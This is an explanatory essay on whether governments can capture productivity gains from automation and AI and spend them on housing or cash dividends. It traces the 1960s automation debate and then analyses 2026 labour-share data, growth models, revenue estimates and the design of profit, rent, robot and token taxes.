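# Directing the gains from automation toward housing and other public provision

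## The question and where it came from

Automation means having machines or software do work that people used to do. Where it succeeds, an economy can produce more with the same labour, or the same amount with less. Economists, politicians and some technology companies have proposed that governments take part of the gain and share it out, either as cash or as things people need, such as homes, health care and education. These proposals raise the questions of whether a government can turn gains from automation into homes, and whether it would do better to give people the money and let them find their own.

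Any plan of this kind has three steps. The government first collects part of the gain, by taxing profits, machines or land, or by owning shares in the companies that profit. It then holds the money, either in the ordinary budget, where the legislature can move it to other uses, or in a separate fund with a rule for how much to take out each year. Finally, it spends the money, either on a universal dividend, which is an equal payment to every resident or citizen out of a public asset or a named revenue, or on provision in kind, which gives people the good itself.

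A plan can manage one step well and still fail. If a tax on highly automated firms raises a great deal, but the government pays it all out to tenants in a city where nobody can get permission to build, the tenants will bid against each other with the new money and landlords may end up with much of it. If the builders and the land are ready, but the revenue depends on the profits of a handful of companies, a bad year for those companies could leave the plan short of money.

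### Gains, rents and public goods

A productivity gain is more output from the same hours of work or other inputs. It is usually measured as output per hour, which is the value of what an economy or industry produces divided by the hours people worked to produce it. If a factory made 1,000 windows a week and now makes 1,200 in the same hours of work, the gain is 20%. That figure doesn't show whether the benefit went to the workers as wages, to the owners as profit or to customers as cheaper windows. The sociologist Daniel Bell warned in The New York Review of Books in August 1965 that output per hour also cannot show whether new machinery, better workers or a speed-up of the work brought the increase. So a government cannot single out the gains from automation and tax them directly. It has to tax something it can see and hope that the gains have ended up there.

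One possible source of money for public provision is economic rent, which is income above what it takes to keep a resource or an investment in its present use. If a city plot's location earns the owner $100,000 a year under offices and would earn $20,000 as a car park, the owner will keep the offices for anything over $20,000. The other $80,000 is economic rent, and a government could tax most of it without giving the owner a reason to change anything. The same applies to a company whose patent or head start earns it more than it needed to justify the investment. Economic rent is hard to measure, because a tax office can see a company's profit but cannot easily tell how much of it investors required before they would put money in.

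Economists define a public good as something that many people can use at once and from which nobody can easily exclude them. Street lighting is the standard example, because one pedestrian's use leaves as much light for the next and the town cannot darken the pavement for people who didn't pay. Private firms supply too little of such goods because they have trouble charging for them. Housing is a private good, since two families cannot occupy the same flat and a lock keeps out anyone who hasn't paid, and a market for it exists nearly everywhere.

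Public provision means that a government pays for or supplies goods or services, whether or not they are public goods. Governments provide housing this way for several reasons. The plainest is that some people cannot afford a decent home. Bad housing also harms people who don't live in it, for example by spreading disease or fire. Some politicians think that poor families given cash would spend too little of it on housing. And sometimes the market does not build enough homes, however much people are willing to pay. The right policy depends on the reason. Cash should be enough if the only problem is low income, but if there are too few homes, it may mostly raise their price, and the government has to get more of them built.

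### The Triple Revolution

Paying people a share of a common gain is an old idea. Thomas Paine argued in the 1790s that landowners owed everyone else a ground rent, and proposed paying it in cash. The link between automation and homes came later, from a recession in the United States. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014) recounts that unemployment there rose from 5.0% in June 1959 to 7.1% in May 1961, and that many labour experts blamed automation. That month, President Kennedy asked Congress for a scheme to retrain several hundred thousand workers over four years.

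On 22 March 1964 a group of academics, writers, union officials and activists calling themselves the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum, "The Triple Revolution". According to the magazine *Dissent*, W. H. Ferry of the Fund for the Republic, the science publisher Gerard Piel and the economist Robert Theobald prepared it. The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the civil rights organiser Bayard Rustin, the Detroit car worker James Boggs and the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, who noted that he was in "broad agreement", "though not entirely so". Two of the revolutions were nuclear weapons and the movement for human rights. The third, and the memorandum's main subject, was "cybernation", the joining of computers to self-regulating machines.

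They argued that people in an industrial economy get the right to consume by holding a job, and that machines were taking over production and needed fewer and fewer workers. Workers who lost their jobs could buy little, so factories made fewer goods and other workers lost their jobs too. The result would be poverty alongside idle factories. More productive capacity would not help, in their view, because the problem was how the country distributed what it could make.

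The committee had only weak evidence for its claim that the industrial system was "no longer viable". Output per hour had risen by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, but that was only three years of fast growth coming out of a recession. Official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5%. The committee estimated that over eight million people wanted work, compared with four million in the official count, and that private industry by its own efforts had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs of 1957–62. These employment figures are signs of a weak labour market.

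The committee therefore demanded that society provide every individual and family with an adequate income "as a matter of right", replacing the existing patchwork of measures from unemployment insurance to poor relief. Its proposals for the transition included training 100,000 more teachers a year, spending $2 billion or more a year on public works, and building 700,000 to 1,000,000 low-cost homes a year, publicly and privately. The housing target equalled about half to two-thirds of all the homes then being built in the United States, which came to about 1.5 million a year.

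The committee wanted to pay for the transition through a tax reform that would redistribute income, with wider use of an excess profits tax. This tax falls on profit above a level the law treats as normal, so it is a rough way to tax economic rent. The committee gave no rate or revenue estimate, did not reserve the money for housing, and did not propose a public fund. The closest it came was asking that unions get a voice in investing their pension and welfare funds, with social use as a major criterion.

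Two signers, Theobald and Boggs, raised doubts in a footnote that bear on the housing target. They held that machines would take up the new openings for conventional work, while people turned to new forms of "work" and "leisure". They therefore thought the transitional programme better suited to an economy of scarcity than to the passage into abundance. This is a strong objection to building houses to create jobs, since machines could in time do the building, but a much weaker one to building them because people need homes, which they would in either economy. The main text partly conceded the point about jobs, warning that it would be "deceptive" to present such spending as likely to bring full employment.

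### The Commission of 1966

Johnson had already asked Congress for a commission on automation when the memorandum reached him, and Congress created one that August. The fourteen members of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress included the economist Robert Solow, the car workers' leader Walter Reuther, Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, and Bell. In their report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), they disagreed both with complacency and with the "extreme view" that the country was close to a glut of productivity that would make paid employment obsolete.

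The Commission wrote that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". Technology determines which workers lose their jobs, while total demand for goods and services determines how many people are out of work and for how long. If the labour force grows by 1.5% a year and output per hour by 2.8%, while average hours fall by 0.3%, output has to grow by about 4% a year to keep unemployment steady. Output grew too slowly for this in the later 1950s. After 1960 it grew by slightly more than 4.5% a year, helped by tax cuts and federal spending, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965, even though automation continued. The Commission found that output per hour in the private economy rose faster from 1947 to 1965, by 3.2% a year, than in the decades up to 1947, when it rose by 2%, but it saw no sharp break.

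That record shows that the Ad Hoc Committee's forecast for the 1960s was wrong, but it doesn't settle the committee's worry about distribution. The economist Wassily Leontief made this point in December 1966, when he reviewed the Commission's report in The New York Review of Books. He compared workers to horses, of which the United States had some twenty million in 1910. As cars, trucks and tractors replaced them, output per working horse soared while the number at work collapsed, and no amount of government spending could have saved their jobs. But horses that owned shares or real estate would have done very well. Leontief thought the issue was how the national product is divided between those who work for hire and those who own capital, land and other natural resources, and that the Commission had avoided it for the sake of a unanimous report. The Commission had looked only ten years ahead,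 and its claim that technology eliminates "jobs, not work" was safer over that span than as a general law.

The two groups agreed more about what to do with the gains than about unemployment. The Commission calculated what twenty years of productivity growth could provide. If the country took all the gains as income, average earnings per head would rise from $3,181 to $5,802. If it took them all as leisure, people could work a 22-hour week by 1985 or retire at 38. The country could also spend some of the gains on health, education, clean air and water, and housing. The Commission declined to say how to divide the gains among these uses, and remarked that the country had no good way to decide.

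Housing fits the theory awkwardly, as the Commission's chapters on unmet community needs show. The Commission separated "individual goods", which each household buys for itself, from "social goods" such as national defence and flood control, where one political decision sets the amount for everybody. It then separated the private needs of people too poor to buy housing, for which it prescribed a minimum income, from public needs that markets do not readily meet, to which it devoted the chapter. Yet it also listed low-income housing among the public needs.

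About 8.5 million households lived in homes that needed complete replacement, and population growth and demolition absorbed nearly all new construction. Even if builders raised their output by over 30%, most of those homes would still be standing in 1970. A minimum income alone would not change that. To make building cheaper, the Commission wanted federal research grants, public housing projects as a first market for factory-made components, and federal construction aid only for towns that brought their building codes into line with a national model. It also asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which the treasury pays households below a set income instead of taxing them. Cost estimates ranged from $2 billion to over $20 billion a year.

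Bell had already argued against the Ad Hoc Committee in his 1965 essay, saying that a country with so many homes, hospitals and transport lines still to build could hardly have run out of work for people to do. He too favoured direct federal spending on housing, so the case for building homes did not depend on who was right about automation.

### What became of these ideas

The Housing and Urban Development Act of 1968 set a target of six million homes for low- and moderate-income families in ten years, or 600,000 a year, slightly below the Ad Hoc Committee's range. The housing historian Alexander von Hoffman (2014) explains that the Vietnam War kept Johnson from asking Congress for the full cost of his social programmes, and the Act relied instead on subsidies to private lenders and developers. By the end of the 1970s its rental programme had produced about 540,000 apartments and its home-ownership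 programme 419,000 houses, about a sixth of the target, though other federal programmes added to the total. The Department of Housing and Urban Development also tried factory building, in a demonstration called Operation Breakthrough that ran from 1969 to 1974. Congress's auditors, in GAO's *Operation Breakthrough* (1976), credited it with useful changes to building codes but concluded that it had not proved most of its methods marketable. The housing market had fallen, the department had suspended its mortgage subsidies, and some of the systems did not save money.

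President Nixon proposed a guaranteed income of $1,600 a year for a family of four with no other income, and the House of Representatives passed his plan by 243 votes to 155 in April 1970, as Alberti and Brown (2013) recount in *The rise and fall of guaranteed income*. The plan stalled in the Senate, where conservatives feared dependency and liberals thought the sum too small, and Nixon dropped it in 1974. Alberti and Brown attribute the loss of interest mainly to a growing faith in markets. Oil shocks and inflation also made it hard to keep talking about abundance. By then the argument was about poverty and welfare, and automation had largely dropped out of it.

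In the 2020s, artificial intelligence that can do office and professional work revived the question the Commission thought it had answered. *AI and the Economy* (2026) restates the Commission's view that technology has destroyed particular jobs without permanently reducing the demand for labour, but leaves open whether AI will do the same. On the other side, *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who hold that workers share in a productivity gain only if the technology makes each worker more productive and they have the bargaining power to claim a share. Britain's hand-weavers lacked that bargaining power when the power loom arrived, and wages stagnated while output rose. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) lists current proposals, including job guarantees, universal basic income (a regular, unconditional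 cash payment to every person) and universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of productive assets and the income from them. Interest has also grown in public funds and public shareholding, neither of which the Ad Hoc Committee had proposed. Senator Bernie Sanders has put forward a bill on public ownership of shares in AI companies, OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, and South Korea has used a fund to direct a windfall toward housing.

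## Who receives the gains from automation before any policy acts

A productivity gain can reach people as higher wages, lower prices, higher profits or higher land rent (the income from owning a location, apart from the building on it). Suppose the window factory, now making 1,200 windows a week instead of 1,000, sells them for $100 each. If the price holds, the factory takes in another $20,000 a week, and the workers and owners divide what remains after paying for the extra glass. If rival factories have bought the same machines, they will cut prices to win each other's customers. At about $83 a window, the factory takes in what it did before, and the gain goes to the buyers. If the factory needs its particular site, perhaps because it is beside the region's only rail depot, the landlord can ask for part of the $20,000 when the lease comes up for renewal.

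The largest share of the gains from automation tends to go to whoever is hardest to replace. Workers do well when employers cannot easily find others or do without them. Owners do well when rivals cannot copy what they have, and if rivals can copy it, customers benefit. Landlords can gain just by owning sites that people want, because nobody can make another site in the same place.

Governments can tax wages, profits and rents because these are recorded in accounts. A customer who pays $83 instead of $100 is $17 better off, but that gain does not appear in any tax record. A plan to collect "a quarter of the gain" would therefore, in practice, collect a quarter of the part that has become income or spending.

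### What happened in the United States in 2026

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Hourly pay rose 0.7% after adjusting for consumer prices; the Bureau's second-quarter release had shown a yearly fall of 0.1%. Profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7%. The labour share, the part of income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, fell to 52.7% in the businesses the Bureau covers, the lowest since its records began in 1947. It was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026).

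The Commerce Department has a broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, which is the total income from producing the country's output. The Main Street Independent (2026) reports, in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6%…*, that 2026 is on track to be the first year since 1929 in which employees received less than half. The Bureau's measure gives a different level because it leaves out farms and government and counts part of what self-employed people earn as pay.

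These numbers don't establish that AI is moving income from workers to shareholders. AI cannot have caused most of the long fall in the labour share, since Crosby takes the figure for 2000 from an article on the decline that the Bureau published in 2017, years before companies were selling chatbots. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune that the productivity gains so far also predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

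Productivity growth has also been close to normal. Output per hour has risen by 2.3% a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the average of 2.2% since 1947. It grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated 3.6% for the same quarter, so a single quarter's figure is weak evidence. In manufacturing, where robots have been replacing people for decades, output per hour fell slightly over the year, so the overall increase came from other sectors. Office workers' use of AI could explain this, but so could several other things.

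The AI boom also adds to national income in ways that don't depend on automation. When a company builds a data centre, the construction counts as output even if nobody ever uses the computers inside. James Hamilton, in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), found that AI investment still contributed a lot to growth, though less after subtracting imported equipment. Companies that sell chips or cloud computing profit from this spending now, whether or not the firms that buy their services later get more done with fewer people.

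Comparing places or firms that use AI a lot with similar ones that do not would give better evidence on cause. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) cite one such comparison by Minniti and colleagues (2025), which found that AI development lowers the labour share across European regions. This gives some support to the worry, though the evidence comes from a different continent and predates the current models. Growiec and colleagues describe AI's economic effects so far as disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. They attribute this to slow adoption and the time companies need to reorganise their work around a new technology.

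### Machines, instructions and the scarce ingredient

Growiec and colleagues mainly study what would happen to each kind of income if AI kept improving and no government stepped in. In their model, production needs both physical capital, which includes buildings, vehicles, robots and computers, and cognitive work, meaning instructions for the machines, which can come from people or AI. For example, a digger needs a driver to move any earth, and the driver could move little without it.

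In symbols, output is Y = F(K, S), where K is physical capital and S is cognitive work, itself a combination of human work H and AI. As an example they use a standard formula:

Y = (αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ)^(1/θ), with θ below zero.

A negative θ means that machines and instructions are poor substitutes for each other. If one becomes plentiful, the other limits production, and the owners of the scarce one get a larger share of the income. The paper gives no numbers, so this example uses illustrative values of 0.4 for α and −1 for θ. With one unit each of machines and cognitive work, output is 1 and the owners of the machines get 40% of it. If cognitive work increases tenfold and the number of machines stays the same, output rises only to about 2.2, because there aren't enough machines to carry out all the instructions. The machine owners' share rises to 87%, and the total income from cognitive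 work falls from 0.6 to about 0.28, even though output has more than doubled.

What this means for people depends on how far AI can do cognitive work without them, and Growiec and colleagues take three cases.

If AI is a tool that helps people but cannot replace them, human attention becomes scarce as AI becomes abundant. The owners of AI receive a growing share of income for a while, and inequality rises. Their share then shrinks toward zero, and workers and owners of capital split income much as before.

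Under partial automation, AI does some essential tasks alone and cannot do others. Workers move into the remaining tasks, where their labour is scarce and pay is high. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. A hospital has to raise nurses' pay to keep them from taking better-paid jobs elsewhere, even if each nurse sees no more patients than before. Output rises much more than when AI is only a tool, and the surge in AI owners' income may last longer, but the shares of income eventually settle at the same levels. Those shares are for workers as a group, and a fifty-year-old translator who cannot retrain as a nurse may never benefit.

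Under full automation, AI does every essential task better than people can, so human work is no longer needed and its share of income goes to zero. AI software can run on any suitable computer or robot, so it becomes abundant and the machines become the bottleneck. The software's share of income may jump at first, but it too falls toward zero, while the share of physical capital rises toward 100%. The gains therefore end up with whoever owns the computing hardware and the robots.

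Only full automation has this result, and it would matter less if everyone owned some capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues quote US values of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for holdings of public company shares. A few people own most of the shares, while the ability to work is spread much more evenly, so moving income from work to capital concentrates it.

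In a country with no leading AI companies, much of the gain may go to owners abroad. The model allows for this. When foreigners collect the profits, inequality inside the country can look lower because the largest incomes are no longer in its statistics, even though the country is poorer. Its government would also have a harder time collecting any of the gain, because the owners live elsewhere.

The labour share can go to zero without wages doing so. If total income triples while the workers' share falls from 60% to 30%, workers as a group are 50% better off. Wages could also collapse, as in the worked example. The outcome depends on how fast people build machines compared with how fast AI improves.

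### Where the model is weakest

The claim that capital ends up with everything depends on AI software outgrowing the supply of machines indefinitely. Yet Growiec and colleagues also assume that capital, cognitive work and output all grow at the same rate in the long run. These two conditions are inconsistent in their own example formula. If the machines in the worked example also multiply tenfold, output is 10 and capital's share returns to 40%. Under full automation, AI would supply almost all of the work that earns the other 60%, so most of that income would go to the owners of the software.

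The model gives good reason to expect workers' share of income to collapse under full automation, but a much weaker basis for predicting whether hardware owners or software owners would gain. That second question matters for whether a government should tax computers and robots or the use of AI models. The authors rank taxes on AI use last because they expect software income to dwindle.

Market power could also stop the economic rent on software from dwindling. The model leaves out companies' ability to charge more than their costs and assumes that each input earns roughly what it contributes. Software that anyone can copy for almost nothing should become cheap. But Growiec and colleagues observe that training the best models is so expensive that a handful of companies dominate the market, and that these companies are probably keeping prices low for now to grow. If they later raise prices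 and nobody can undercut them, they will keep earning rent however abundant the software is.

The model also omits land, as the paper acknowledges. By the paper's logic, the slowest-growing essential input should gain. Data centres and factories stand on land, and the quantity of land hardly grows. The paper cites an estimate that natural resources receive less than 5% of income, a share that has been fairly flat, so a large shift of income to landowners is possible but not yet a trend.

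The last gap is prices. The model has only one product, so nothing can become cheap while something else stays expensive. It therefore cannot represent a worker whose pay buys ten times as much software but only the same small flat, although much of the argument for public housing is about such workers. And because the model does not specify how people decide what to save and spend, it can give directions of change but no dates or amounts.

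Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models part of the spending side, with households that earn, save and gain or lose skills. In his pessimistic scenario, automation cuts the paid work of low-skilled people to about a fifth of its previous level and raises that of high-skilled people by about a fifth. Old equipment becomes obsolete about three times as fast, fewer people move up into skilled work, and few households own the firms that gain. Household consumption ends up lower than it would have been without automation. With stronger productivity gains, less disruption and wider ownership, consumption and output both rise.

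Bayraktar chose the pessimistic numbers as a stress test, and changing only the assumption about skills raises consumption substantially. The results are therefore not a forecast, but they imply that whether people gain at all depends partly on ownership, because households can't spend profits that don't reach them. Using rough American data on AI use, share ownership and spending habits, Bayraktar places the United States near the boundary between the two outcomes.

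### Does an equal payment reduce inequality?

Growiec and colleagues write that a universal basic income on its own is neutral for inequality, because adding the same sum to everybody's income leaves the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) unchanged. This claim bears on every proposal for a universal dividend, and it is correct when inequality is measured in dollars. If one person has $20,000 a year and another has $100,000, giving each of them $20,000 raises their incomes to $40,000 and $120,000, and the gap is still $80,000.

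But most people would call the second situation less unequal, because the richer person used to have five times as much as the poorer one and now has three times as much. The Gini coefficient for the pair falls from 0.33 to 0.25. Growiec and colleagues say the Gini would change only "slightly", but the size of the change depends on the size of the payment. A payment worth 10% of average income cuts the Gini by about 9%, which would lower the American figure from 0.42 to 0.38.

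The claim is also false under the measure they chose. They divide each income by the average before calculating the variance, so that economic growth doesn't distort the comparison. The payment raises the average but doesn't change the dollar gaps between incomes, so this scaled variance falls, from 0.44 to 0.25 for the two people in the example.

They make a stronger point when they add that it matters who pays. The example added $40,000 without taxing anyone. If the government instead taxes both people's incomes, $20,000 and $100,000, at 25%, it raises $30,000 and can give each of them $15,000. They end up with $30,000 and $90,000, again a ratio of three to one. If the government had charged each of them a flat $15,000 and handed it back, nothing would have changed. An equal payment reduces relative inequality as long as the rich put in more dollars than the poor do, and the reduction is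 larger when more of the money comes from the top. A dividend from a public asset, such as a state's oil field, comes closest to the case with no taxpayer.

### What a quarter of the gain would raise

This estimate of how much a government could collect assumes that productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than it otherwise would, people work the same hours, and the government gets a quarter of the extra output. American GDP was running at $31.4 trillion a year at the end of 2025 (Ball State University Center for Business and Economic Research, *Gross Domestic Product*, 2026). It grew at an annual rate of 6.2% before adjusting for inflation in the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026), and is now about $33 trillion. The baseline without the extra growth is the Congressional Budget Office's projection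 that real GDP will grow an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036 (*The Budget and Economic Outlook*, 2026).

If the economy grows 2.8% in a year instead of 1.8%, it ends the year $330 billion larger than it would have been. A quarter of that is about $82 billion, or about $240 for each of roughly 340 million residents. It is also about 4% of the 2026 federal deficit, which the Congressional Budget Office estimates at $1.9 trillion.

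After ten years the economy would be $43.5 trillion instead of $39.4 trillion, in today's prices. A quarter of the difference is about $1 trillion a year, or $3,000 per resident. Revenue grows twelvefold over the decade because each year's extra point of growth adds to all the earlier ones. The government would collect about $5.2 trillion over the ten years, most of it in the later years. A plan that has to build homes in its first two or three years would have little of this money to spend unless the government borrowed against later revenue.

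Existing taxes could supply part of this money. The House Budget Committee (2026) gives the Budget Office's projection of federal revenue as 17.5% of GDP for 2026. If existing taxes took the same share of the extra output, they would raise about $58 billion of the first year's $82 billion and about $700 billion of the trillion in year ten. Congress would need new taxes or shareholdings only for the remainder, around $300 billion a year by year ten. But if the gain goes mostly to profits, existing taxes will probably take less than 17.5% of it, since payroll taxes fall only on wages. Congress also already spends much more than it collects, so other programmes and the deficit would compete for any of this revenue that went into the ordinary budget.

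The revenue estimate also depends on the hours people work. If people work half a percent less each year, by choice or because they cannot find work, half of the extra GDP growth disappears, and revenue in year ten falls from $1 trillion to about $500 billion. The Commission of 1966 rightly counted shorter hours as a good way to take the gains, but the government collects no tax on leisure.

### Small and large forecasts

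The extra percentage point is an assumption, and economists' forecasts of AI's effect fall both above and below it. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) is near the low end. Acemoglu estimated that within ten years companies could profitably use AI for about 4.6% of the economy's tasks, weighted by their value, and would save about 14% of the cost of each. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade, or less than a tenth of a point a year.

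The dispute is over the 4.6%, since the multiplication is hard to argue with. Acemoglu took that figure from studies of what the models of the early 2020s could do. Growiec and colleagues cite measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete doubles every seven months, or grows more than tenfold in two years. If companies can put those abilities to use, 4.6% is far too low, though it could still be about right for the period Acemoglu was forecasting if reorganising the work takes them a decade.

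In 2023 economists at Goldman Sachs forecast that widespread use of generative AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over ten years. They assumed that most displaced workers would find other jobs, so the economy would gain from their new work as well as from the automation. This is close to the partial automation case, in which workers move to tasks that AI does not do.

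Some forecasts are much larger. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued in 2023 that AI able to replace people across most work could plausibly speed up economic growth about tenfold. Human labour grows slowly, but companies could use the output of AI workers to build more computers and run more AI workers. They thought regulation and physical bottlenecks might prevent this, and that high confidence either way was unwarranted.

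For a government that collects a quarter of the gain, the more moderate forecasts already imply very different sums in year ten:

| Assumption | Extra GDP in year ten | A quarter of it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu: 0.66% over the decade | $260 billion | $65 billion |
| One extra point a year | $4.1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs: 1.5 extra points a year | $6.2 trillion | $1.6 trillion |

In the forecasts with the largest gains, AI replaces people most completely, so wages would make up the smallest share of the extra income. The United States raises much of its federal revenue by taxing wages, so if AI becomes as powerful as Erdil and Besiroglu think it might, the tax system will be poorly suited to collecting revenue from an enormous amount of new income.

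## Taxes on automation, AI and the profits they produce

When an American company earns more because machines do more of its work, it pays a 21% federal tax on its profits. Its shareholders pay tax on their dividends and on gains from selling shares. Together, these taxes take less from a dollar of AI profit than the government collects on average from a dollar of well-off people's income. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates the difference.

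The Congressional Budget Office expects tax to take about 6% of the income from new equipment and 21% of the income from new business buildings when those investments earn only what investors require. Dynan and colleagues use a rough average of 10%. Profit above the required return is taxed at about 28%, because the corporate tax takes 21% and capital gains tax takes about 9% of the rest. The capital gains figure is low because shareholders pay nothing until they sell, and if they die first, their heirs never pay tax on the gain made before the death. If half of AI's profits are required return, the average rate is 19%, which Dynan and colleagues cut to 15% to allow for evasion. By comparison, the richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9% on all their income.

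In the most extreme scenario, productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than the Budget Office projects, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth. After thirty years, federal debt is lower by 49% of GDP than it would otherwise have been. If the same households received that income as a mixture of wages and profits, debt would be lower by 94% of GDP. At a rate of 15%, existing taxes would raise about $620 billion from the extra $4.1 trillion of output in year ten. A government that wanted a quarter of the gain would have to raise another $400 billion a year.

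A government could tax AI at several points between the chip factory and the shareholder. Compute means the chips and computer time that AI runs on. A token is the unit in which AI companies count text, usually a short word or part of one.

| Tax | What it falls on | Who pays the government | What it discourages | How people avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate profit tax | Sales minus deductible costs | Profitable companies | Investments that only just satisfy investors | Reporting profits in low-tax countries |
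| Tax on economic rent | Profit above the required return | Companies with unusually high returns | Nothing, if the government measures the rent correctly | Reporting profits elsewhere, disputing the required return |
| Tax on capital income | Dividends, interest, gains on shares | Shareholders and lenders | Saving, selling shares | Holding shares until death, moving abroad |
| Robot tax | Machines that replace workers, or their use | Companies that use them | Replacing workers | Relabelling the machines, producing abroad |
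| Compute tax | Chips, server time or electricity | Data centre operators or their customers | Building and using data centres | Building elsewhere |
| Token tax | Text or data that an AI model processes | AI companies or their customers | Buying AI services | Running models in-house, buying from abroad |
| Levy on AI revenue | Sales of AI services in a country | AI companies | Selling AI services there | Reporting the sales elsewhere |

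Whoever pays a tax to the government may not bear its burden. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives the example of a tax on AI companies that customers end up paying through higher prices. Economists call the way the burden is finally divided the tax's incidence. It depends mostly on whether customers, the company or its investors can most easily stop buying, selling or investing.

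### Profit above the required return

Suppose a company can spend $1 million on an AI system that will bring in $1.2 million after a year and then be worthless. Its investors want an 8% return, so they need $1.08 million back, and the remaining $120,000 is economic rent. If the government takes half of the rent, the company still has $60,000 more than its investors require, so it buys the system. Even if the system brought in only $1.09 million, the rent would be $10,000, the government would take $5,000, and the system would still be worth buying.

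An ordinary 50% tax on all profit would stop the weaker project. The government would take $45,000 of the $90,000 profit, leaving investors with a 4.5% return when they wanted 8%, so they would put their money somewhere else.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, describe a cash-flow tax, which the tax office can apply without knowing what return the investors wanted. The company deducts the whole cost of an investment in the year it spends the money, but cannot deduct interest. At a rate of 50%, the company in the example saves $500,000 in tax when it buys the $1 million system and pays $600,000 in tax when the system brings in $1.2 million a year later. It has put in $500,000 and kept $600,000, so it earns the same 20% as it would with no tax. The government has also put in $500,000 and got back $600,000. It has in effect bought half of the project, and it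 gains only if the project earns more than the money could have earned elsewhere.

Letting companies deduct interest as well would turn the tax into a subsidy. The company could borrow its $500,000 at 8%, owe $540,000 at the end of the year, and get $20,000 of that back by deducting the interest. If the system returned only 5%, the company would have $525,000 after tax to cover a net debt of $520,000, so it would make money by borrowing at 8% to invest at 5%. Korinek and Lockwood note that American law already combines fast write-offs with interest deductions, which can push the tax rate on debt-financed investment below zero.

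Risk makes rent much harder to tax in an industry like AI. Suppose ten companies each spend $1 billion trying to build the best model. Nine lose everything and the tenth takes in $12 billion. Investors wanted a 20% return because the odds were so poor, and as a group they got exactly that. The industry has earned no rent, although the winner seems to have made $10.8 billion more than investors required. A 50% tax on that sum would leave investors with $6.6 billion for the $10 billion they put in, and they would be unlikely to fund another round. If the government also covered half of each loser's shortfall, it would collect $5.4 billion and pay out $5.4 billion. Net revenue of zero would be correct, since there was no rent to tax, but legislatures seldom want to pay failed technology companies.

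A windfall tax that Congress announces after the winners are known can seem harmless to investment but still deter later investors. A permanent tax that shares losses as well as gains would not deter them, but it would raise less. A tax on every company's economic rent would also spare the government from deciding which companies are AI companies. Faivre and Cen discuss making companies report their AI profits separately or put their AI business in its own subsidiary. Either method gives a company with many lines of business a reason to shift profits between its AI business and the others.

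### What a robot tax does

A robot tax can change whether a company replaces a worker with a machine. Suppose a warehouse pays $50,000 a year to employ a packer, and a machine that could do the job costs $42,000 a year, including the return its investors require. Installing the machine saves $8,000 a year. If the government charges $5,000 a year per machine, the company still installs it and keeps $3,000 of the saving. If the charge is $10,000, the company keeps the packer, the government collects nothing, and the $8,000 that could have gone to the owners, the customers or the public is never saved. A robot tax therefore raises money only where it is smaller than the saving, which differs from job to job.

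With a 25% tax on profit instead, the company would keep $6,000 of the $8,000 and still install the machine. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows this algebraically. If π is a company's profit and t is the tax rate, the amount of automation that makes π largest also makes (1 − t)π largest, so the tax doesn't change how much the company automates. In practice, this holds only if the company can deduct the machine's full cost.

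The paper counts this against profit taxes because it is about how to slow automation. In its model, companies as a group automate too much because each one ignores the sales that others lose when its laid-off workers spend less. Unlike a profit tax, a charge on each automated task would discourage this. But a profit tax leaves the gains from automation in place, which is an advantage for a government that wants to use them to pay for homes.

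The measure usually called the first robot tax is milder than either example. In 2017 South Korea reduced a tax break for companies that invest in automation. Faivre and Cen cite research suggesting that the change may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs. The European Parliament rejected a motion for a robot tax in the same year.

### Why economists usually oppose taxing machines

The economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees made the main argument against such taxes in 1971. They held that a government should tax what people earn and buy rather than the inputs businesses use to make other things.

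Suppose a firm can make a window with $100 of labour or $80 of machine time. If the government taxes the machine time at $30, the firm goes back to using labour, the buyer pays $100 and the government gets nothing. If the government instead puts a $20 tax on every window, however it is made, the firm uses the machine and the buyer still pays $100. The government collects $20, which it can give to the displaced window-makers or spend on building homes, and nobody else is worse off than under the machine tax.

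Their result depends on the strong assumption that the government can tax each kind of work and each kind of consumer good at its own rate, and can tax away pure profit. Economists who find a case for taxing robots mostly assume the government cannot do these things.

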